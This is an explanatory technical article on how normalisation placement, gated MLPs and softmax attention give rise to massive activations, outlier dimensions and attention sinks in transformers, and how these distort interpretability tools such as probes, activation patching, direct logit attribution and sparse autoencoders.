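# How architecture and normalisation choices affect the interpretability of language models

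## How a transformer is built and what interpretability tools assume about it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good, but nobody specifies what the weights should compute. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they do compute by examining activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. This work has recently become more practical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the AI company Anthropic wants monitoring that looks inside its models because their written reasoning may reveal less and less. For instance, its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

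Methods for examining activations rely on assumptions about how the network is built. Almost every language model today is a transformer, but transformers differ in where they rescale their activations, which nonlinear function they apply, and whether their attention has a way to do nothing. Developers chose most of these details to make training stable and fast, with little thought for later inspection, and some of the choices undermine these methods.

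### From tokens to output scores

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with seven billion weights, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, with a few hundred coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), and each block adds its output to the running vector. After layer $\ell$ the vector is therefore a plain sum:

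$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the table. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for this sum. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one block adds stays there for all later blocks unless one of them cancels it.

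Attention blocks move information between positions. A block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For every position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

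Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. The weights $a_{ij}$ are all positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to everything, even when nothing is relevant. Code usually concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, because that runs faster. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to summing the outputs of separate heads, which is easier to analyse.

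The MLP block works on each position by itself. In the original design it multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry separately and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$. The entries in the middle are the neurons, and each neuron, when active, adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream. Llama and many later models use a gated version called SwiGLU:

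$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right)$$

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so a gated neuron's value is the product of two different functions of the same input.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

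### Why there are normalisation layers

The account so far leaves out a step that comes before every block in a modern model. A normalisation layer rescales a vector by the vector's own size. The older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ coordinates:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

In this formula $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant (about $10^{-5}$) that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the shift:

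$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, give the usual explanation for why training needs normalisation: without it, the inputs to a layer shift whenever training updates the layers before it, which makes the gradients (the signals that tell training how to change each weight) unstable and slows learning. They add that other researchers credit normalisation with stopping activations from growing out of control. Normalisation also makes oversized weights change more slowly. If a weight matrix whose output passes through RMSNorm becomes ten times larger, the normalised output stays the same and the matrix's gradient becomes ten times smaller.

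Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm for speed. It matched LayerNorm's quality in their tests and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. It has since become the standard choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it. One drawback, according to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026), is that activations can vary more from layer to layer because RMSNorm does not fix their mean.

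The position of the layer matters at least as much as its formula. The original transformer normalised the residual stream after adding each block's output, an arrangement known as post-norm. Pre-norm models normalise only the copy that a block takes as its input. With $F$ for the block, the two are:

$$\text{post-norm: } h \leftarrow \text{Norm}(h + F(h)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } h \leftarrow h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$$

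Xiong, Yang and colleagues proved in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) that a post-norm model has very large gradients near its output when training begins. Engineers had handled this with warm-up, which means starting with tiny update steps and gradually enlarging them. Without warm-up, the post-norm model scored 8.45 on a German-to-English translation task, measured in BLEU, a metric of translation quality, compared with about 34 with warm-up. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up and reached comparable results in less time.

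Nearly all developers switched to pre-norm for this reason. But a pre-norm model doesn't rescale the residual stream itself until the end, so large values can build up in it. Some models limit this with sandwich norm, which normalises each block's output as well as its input.

### Extreme values in trained models

Trained transformers contain values far outside the ordinary range. Outlier dimensions are coordinates of the residual stream that are unusually large across most tokens. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) cites values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Massive activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, but occur in only a few coordinates at a few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the largest reaches 2,622, while the median magnitude is 0.2 (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Massive Activations in Large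 Language Models*). The two phenomena are easy to confuse, but they never fell in the same coordinates in the two Llama 2 models where Sun, Chen and colleagues compared them.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that the first token receives almost 80% of all attention on a typical prompt to Llama 405B. Sinks and massive activations often occur at the same tokens, and in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) identify pre-norm as the main design choice that makes them coincide.

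One such value makes a normalisation layer shrink the vector's ordinary coordinates almost to zero. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream. If one of them is 2,622, the RMS of the whole vector is about 41 or more, so normalisation reduces an ordinary entry of 0.2 to less than 0.005 before the learned scaling. Later blocks therefore receive almost nothing of that token except its extreme coordinates.

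### Four tools and their assumptions

Probing is the oldest of the common tools. A researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, labels each input for some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a statement is true, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this alone does not show that the model uses the information. Probing works best when the directions in activation space are of comparable scale. A simple classifier constrained to small weights will struggle to detect a signal of size 0.2 beside a coordinate in the thousands, and measures of similarity between activations have the same weakness. Pre-norm threatens this assumption by letting a few coordinates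 grow, and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights during training) probably does the same for outlier dimensions.

Activation patching tests whether a component causally affects a model's output. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher reruns the first prompt but replaces the activation at one head or layer with the one recorded from the second. If the prediction moves towards "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. Testing every component this way requires a separate run for each, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation, $a' - a$, by the gradient of the output with respect to the original activation, $a$. The estimate is exact only if the network responds linearly to the change. Both methods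 assume that the inserted activation alters one contribution without rescaling the others. Normalisation layers can break this assumption, because an insertion that changes the size of the residual stream also rescales everything else in it.

Direct logit attribution makes the most literal use of the running sum. Since the final vector is a sum of outputs $c$ from the individual components, the score of a token $t$ splits into one term per component:

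$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{c} u_t \cdot c$$

where $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for that token and $s$ is the RMS that the last normalisation layer divides by. A researcher can then report that one head added 2.1 to the score of "Paris" and a certain MLP block took away 0.4. This assumes that contributions add up, and the design choice that threatens it is the final normalisation, because $s$ depends on all the components together. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, and so do Barez and colleagues. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, state the condition that makes this legitimate: the layer behaves like a linear step as long as its divisor counts as a constant. That is fair for a single recorded run. Once a researcher removes a component, $s$ changes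 too, and with it every other term.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce a model's activation vector $x$ while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and others soon applied it to large models. However, SAEs reproduce activations only roughly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that replacing activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE reduced performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of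 the computing power.

SAEs assume that concepts are directions and that few are active at a time. They also depend more heavily than probes on values having comparable scale, because training usually minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ between a vector $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In a Llama 2 7B vector, a 1% error on a coordinate of 2,000 adds 400 to the squared error, while losing all the other 4,095 coordinates would add about 164 if each had a magnitude of 0.2. Unless researchers rescale the data or exclude the extreme tokens, training therefore mainly reduces the error on a few very large values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes part of the instability of SAE features to this.

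### Whether single coordinates mean anything

The simplest way to interpret a network would be to look at one coordinate of its activations at a time. This approach depends on the activation space having a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the optimiser singles out.

In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Blocks read from it and add to it through matrices, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would produce a model that behaves identically. An individual coordinate, such as coordinate 1,415, should therefore be no more meaningful than a random direction. In the hidden layer of an MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result.

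Outlier dimensions contradict the theory that the residual stream has no privileged basis, since a large feature along a random direction would spread over all the coordinates instead of standing out in one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. They also ruled out rounding errors. This left the optimiser Adam as the most likely cause, because it scales the update of each weight individually and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. Their conclusion was provisional, but a later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports it with small models that showed no privileged basis in the residual stream when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Both experiments used models far smaller than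 today's.

Even where the axes are privileged, many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps do little harm if few concepts are active at once. Because of this idea, researchers shifted their focus from neurons to SAEs. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and note that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

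The case against it has grown stronger during 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, though he offers this as a working hypothesis. The activation function complicates all these interpretations of neurons, because a gated neuron can also take large negative values. It then adds the opposite of its usual direction, so a description based only on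 its positive values covers half of what it does.

### Whether attention weights show where information comes from

Attention weights can be read without a special tool, but they don't measure how much information a head takes from each token. Each weight is a number between zero and one that links a token to an earlier one, and the head multiplies it by the earlier token's value vector. Because value vectors differ in length, a weight of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the information came from that token. In one Gemma 7B head that Barbero and colleagues examined, the first token had the shortest value vector, so the head could place most of its attention there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. A token that absorbs attention in this way is called a sink. The problem comes from softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when the head has no information to move. Ferrando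 and colleagues therefore describe measures that multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, which gives a sink token a low score when its value vector is short.

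## Checking a model for massive activations and attention sinks

Most pretrained transformers contain both massive activations and attention sinks, but the affected layers and tokens differ between models, so a researcher has to locate them in each model before analysing it. To do this, the researcher runs the model once on a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and records the residual stream after every layer and the attention weights of every head. The researcher then measures the largest coordinates in each layer, the length of the residual vector at each token position, the share of variance along the strongest direction, and the share of heads with a sink.

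### Four measurements and what they warn of

Plotting the three largest activation magnitudes in each layer beside the median shows which layers have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest reaches 7,100 against a median of 0.3. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, which a fixed threshold misses. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) therefore use the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They warn that this ratio can rise during training even as the massive activation shrinks, because the median falls faster. If the largest magnitudes jump at one layer, then from that layer on, distances and dot products between raw activations mostly reflect a few coordinates.

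Plotting vector length against token position shows which tokens have the spikes. If only the first position stands out, the researcher can leave it out of the analysis. If full stops, line breaks or words such as "of" stand out too, it is safer to exclude tokens by vector length. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In an early layer, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8% of tokens, about one per 128-token passage, which indicates a wide gap in length between ordinary and extreme tokens. In a late layer, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 still worked but the cutoff of 20 removed nothing, so a cutoff that suits one layer may fail in another.

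The direction along which a layer's activations vary most is the first principal component, or PC1. The PC1 share is the fraction of all variance that lies along it:

$$\text{PC1 share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. A few extreme tokens can push this close to 100%. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest coordinates of a spiking token average about 2,557 and −1,507. If one token in 128 has these values and all other coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.3, over 99% of the variance lies along a single direction, even though 127 of the 128 tokens are ordinary. Any method that judges itself by explained variance, as sparse autoencoders do, will then mainly report how well it handles that direction.

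The PC1 share has to be measured at every layer, both with and without the first token. If it drops sharply without the first token, the problem is confined to that position. In Pythia-160M, a small research model with twelve layers, Delisle and Tan found a share of 5% in the token embeddings, 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fourth. It stayed above 87% through the ninth layer and returned to 6% after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies of the model, the share stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout, so the dominant direction comes from training. The share also depends on passage length: in a middle layer of the trained model, it was 88% with 128-token passages but 33% with 2,049-token passages, presumably because spiking tokens make up a smaller part of a long text.

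The sink ratio concerns attention. For one head and a text of $T$ tokens, the average attention that position $k$ receives is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{tk}$$

Using texts of 64 tokens, Sun, Canziani and colleagues count a head as having a sink if $\alpha_k$ is above 0.3 at some position in the first half of the text. This threshold is fairly strict, since a head that spread its attention evenly would have an $\alpha_k$ of about 0.07 at the first token. In a Llama-style model with seven billion weights that they trained, 46% of heads had a sink. A high proportion of such heads is a reason not to treat attention maps as a record of where information comes from. This measurement is necessary even in a model without spikes, because some designs produce sinks without them. It should also cover every position, because McClendon and colleagues found that the sink is not always the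 first token.

### The first descriptions in 2023 and 2024

Researchers discovered the two phenomena separately. By 2022, work on storing models at lower numerical precision had described outlier dimensions. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks and used them to help a model process long streams of text by keeping the sink tokens in memory.

Sun, Chen and colleagues connected attention sinks to massive activations in 2024. They noticed that after massive activations appear at a token, attention in later layers concentrates on that token. These tokens include the first token and some full stops and line breaks. To test whether the activations matter, the researchers changed the activations' values at the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering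 and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting four ordinary activations to zero did no harm, and neither did setting the massive activations to their average values, which left accuracy at 69%.

These results suggest that a massive activation carries almost no information about the particular text, although the model depends on it. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared it to a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. Zeroing a spiking token's activation is therefore a misleading test of importance, because the damage may come entirely from removing the constant and have little to do with whatever else the activation contains.

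They also suggested that models use these tokens because every later position can attend to the first token, and because repurposing a punctuation token's vector loses little meaning. They observed that the spikes emerge within a single layer, but did not identify the computation that produces them.

### How a spike forms, persists and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out most of that computation in March 2026 by following pretrained Llama and Qwen models block by block. It begins in the early attention blocks. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every head it attends to itself with a weight of exactly one. Attention then only multiplies the token's normalised vector by a matrix that is the same for every prompt, which pushes the vector towards a particular direction $s$. The token's identity hardly matters, since between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary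 spiked when placed first in the seven models tested. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed since the start of training. Tokens that spiked in first position rarely did so elsewhere.

Full stops and line breaks at later positions can reach the same direction. Their embeddings align closely with the normalisation layer's learned scaling $\gamma$, so the layer's output for them is unusually large. Many early heads then attend from such a token mainly to itself, so it is processed almost like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

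An early gated MLP then turns the alignment into a spike. SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. If it did so for all of the MLP's neurons, each neuron would multiply two linear functions of the normalised input $x$, and output coordinate $k$ would be a quadratic function of $x$:

$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} \cdot x)(w_{\text{up}}^{(i)} \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x$$

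Here $w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ and $w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}$ are the weights of neuron $i$, and the matrix $S_k$ collects all the products. For the few coordinates that spike, $S_k$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than the rest, with $s$ as its unit eigenvector. Since normalisation gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$ once $\gamma$ is folded into the weights, the output simplifies to

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

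where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. By this formula, a token with a cosine of 0.8 to $s$ gets 256 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.05. The spiking coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

After that, the spike persists because each block adds its output to the residual stream, and blocks in the middle layers add values to the spiking coordinates that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in a network without residual connections, spikes still emerge in early layers but largely fail to propagate. In an ordinary model, one or more blocks near the end cancel the spike by outputting values of similar size and opposite sign. The table gives the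 layers that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified, counted from one.

| Model | Layers in total | Spike forms in | Spike cancels in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The overall sequence is well supported, but the explanation of the amplifier needs correcting. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged at spiking tokens. This was approximately true in only one of six models, Llama 2 7B, the model in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues demonstrated their mechanism. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of only 0.23.

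Mao and colleagues trace the spike to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token of a random sequence, while all other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. They then fed random vectors to the MLP. Its output spiked when they moved a vector's largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

In their account, the growth is still quadratic, because a neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, and both grow in proportion to an input coordinate when it becomes very large. SiLU only switches off the neurons whose gate becomes negative. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron dominates the rest, and it adds mostly to the residual stream coordinates that spike.

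One result fits this account less well. When Mao and colleagues set coordinate 894 at the first token to zero, that token still received about 89% of the attention in the next layer. Its share fell to 46% only when they set the coordinate to strongly negative values, so a large positive value there cannot be the only thing that sustains the sink.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the normalisation layer before the MLP also contributes to massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, the first token looks ordinary until layer 7, where its values line up with the largest entries of $\gamma$. RMSNorm therefore enlarges it far more than the other tokens, and the MLP then does most of the amplification. Qwen3-4B has no special token at the start of a text, so a single unusual embedding cannot be the cause. A gated MLP is not necessary, since GPT-2 and Pythia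 develop massive activations with ordinary MLPs.

### How normalisation makes spiking tokens alike

Since normalisation leaves little of a spiking token except its extreme coordinates, different spiking tokens become nearly identical. Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates and a token's vector is $(3000, 3, -4, 5)$. Ignoring the learned scaling, RMSNorm divides it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{3000^2 + 3^2 + (-4)^2 + 5^2}{4}} \approx 1500$$

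which gives about $(2, 0.002, -0.003, 0.003)$. A second token with the same spike but different ordinary coordinates, $(3000, -6, 2, 1)$, becomes about $(2, -0.004, 0.001, 0.001)$. The next block gets practically the same input from both. Without the spike, a vector such as $(2, 3, -4, 5)$ would become about $(0.5, 0.8, -1.1, 1.4)$, with all four coordinates still distinguishable.

Spiking tokens also end up with nearly identical normalised vectors in real models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of spiking tokens in Llama 2 7B differed before the spike formed but had cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards. Shi and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B across inputs from different tasks. Because the normalised vectors are nearly constant, so are the keys that attention heads compute from them. Heads whose queries lie close to these keys will attend to spiking tokens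 on almost any prompt, which makes those tokens sinks.

The ordinary coordinates remain in the residual stream, so a probe that rescales each coordinate separately might decode them even in layers whose blocks can barely read them. Once a late block cancels the spike, normalisation no longer suppresses these coordinates and later blocks can read them again.

### Why training might produce spikes

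In the example above, a spike of 30,000 would give almost the same normalised vector as one of 3,000, because no normalised coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. The forward pass, in which the model computes its output, therefore does little to explain why training produces such large spikes. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the explanation in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

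Their argument begins with the attention sink. Many later tokens take a share of their output from the sink's value vector $v_s$, so the gradients of all those tokens flow back to it:

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $g_t$ is the gradient that arrives at the head's output for position $t$. If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink 80% of their attention, it collects the equivalent of 800 gradients, although some may cancel. A large activation reduces this pressure, because RMSNorm shrinks the gradients that pass back through it:

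$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert \le \frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}\, \lVert g_y \rVert$$

where $g_y$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Making a vector ten times longer reduces this upper limit to a tenth. On this account, massive activations grow during training because they protect sink tokens from excessive gradients.

Chen and Yao trained Llama-style models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion weights and found the predicted pattern. Gradients on keys and values were much larger at the first token than elsewhere, and normalisation reduced gradients almost exactly in inverse proportion to vector length. They then trained versions with an alternative form of relief, called V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ with

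$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\, v$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that each head can learn. This barely affects long value vectors but strongly shrinks short ones, along with their gradients, and sink tokens tend to have short ones. The sinks remained and even strengthened in several layers, while the first token's activations became clearly smaller.

This is good evidence that sinks do not need such large spikes, but it doesn't isolate gradients as the cause. V-scale also makes it easier for a sink token to contribute almost nothing in the forward pass, and that alone might reduce the need for a spike. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they tested only small dense models and that they do not explain the whole course of training.

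McClendon and colleagues followed up with experiments on a model of 51 million weights and released versions of Pythia. When they removed large coordinates from a sink token one at a time, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the token's overall RMS, as the theory predicts. The largest coordinate had no special role, and removing it changed the RMS by only about 5%. The theory explains why activations should be large but not why they stop growing. Weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero during training, seems to limit them. When the researchers switched it off near the peak, the overall scale of activations kept rising.

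The accounts partly answer different questions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how a finished model produces a spike, while Chen and Yao explain why training might reward one. The accounts also disagree about whether spikes or sinks come first. In the forward account, spikes give attention heads a constant vector to use as a sink, whereas in the gradient account sinks cause the spikes. Both could be true at different stages. Mao and colleagues weakened a sink in a finished model by changing the input that triggers the spike, and Chen and Yao weakened spikes during training without weakening sinks. The evidence is stronger for the mechanism in finished models, since researchers have traced it in many models with billions of weights.

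Researchers also disagree about whether models need spikes. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million weights with two residual streams, one for intermediate work and a protected one for the final answer. Spikes reappeared at the first token of the protected stream, smaller but more concentrated. The paper interprets this as a sign that spikes serve a function. Sun, Canziani and colleagues consider spikes a by-product of pre-norm, because other normalisation schemes suppressed them without hurting language modelling. These findings are compatible if spikes are useful only in certain designs.

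### Where spikes sit in different models

Closely related models can differ in which tokens spike. Sun, Chen and colleagues found spikes only at the first token in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 7B also has them at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

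These differences determine whether leaving out the first token solves the problem. Delisle and Tan measured the PC1 share in the middle layer of several models, using passages of up to 128 tokens. For two models, they repeated the measurement without the start token that some tokenizers automatically put before the text.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
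| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position cuts the share from 97% to 3%, but only if the text begins with the start token. Without that token, extreme values remain at later positions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%, so dropping the first token is not enough to clean the data. In Gemma-2-2B, the share falls to 15% when the analysis excludes all special tokens, and the dominant direction almost disappears if there is no start token. Researchers should therefore run the checks with the same tokenizer settings as the analysis.

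Delisle and Tan confirmed the contrast between Llama and Qwen with an intervention. They replaced each token's PC1 component with the average over all tokens, which raised the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token's position instead left the loss at 2.60, so position alone predicts the component well enough in Llama. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, and the position average still raised it to 4.44. Which tokens spike in Qwen must therefore depend partly on the text.

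The affected coordinates can change even when the architecture and training data stay the same. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no two shared any of their three largest sink coordinates. A list of coordinates to exclude is therefore valid only for the model it came from, and researchers need to repeat the checks after retraining.

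## Probing and comparing activations when a few dimensions dominate

Extreme values do most damage to methods that compare whole activation vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000 and each has a length of $\sqrt{10{,}001}$, so their cosine is 0.9999. Without the first coordinate they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. If the first coordinate is 100 for every token, it makes all the tokens look alike while carrying no information about any of them.

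### Rogue dimensions and word frequency

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 coordinates per vector. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each model, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and split each pair's cosine similarity into 768 terms, one per coordinate. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for 97%.

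A large coordinate that never varied would add the same amount to every comparison and leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore tested the effect of the dominant coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, by deleting them and recomputing the cosines. After they deleted one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. A list of nearest neighbours from these layers thus depends mostly on one to three coordinates. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the same coordinates had little influence on the model's predictions and responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

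Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the values of two outlier dimensions in BERT, 308 and 381, correlated with how common a token was in the training text. Two words' activations can therefore look similar merely because both words are common. These dimensions did matter to the model. Zeroing both in every layer of a fine-tuned BERT cut its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%, while zeroing two random dimensions changed nothing. This conflicts less than it seems to with Timkey and van Schijndel's result, because they zeroed dimensions in single layers and also found the weakest mismatch in BERT.

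### Whether outlier dimensions are noise

Work on newer models suggests that many outlier dimensions carry information. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. This gave 4 to 38 outliers per model. Zeroing them lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

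The outlier dimensions push predictions towards frequent words. Pythia-12B normally predicted 7,504 different tokens, but it predicted 11,116 without the outliers. With only the outliers, it predicted 195, most often "the" and "a". Frequent words are a sensible default when the model's prediction is uncertain, and the other dimensions can outweigh that default. Some models barely use their outliers, however. Zeroing them in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B reduced performance by less than half a point.

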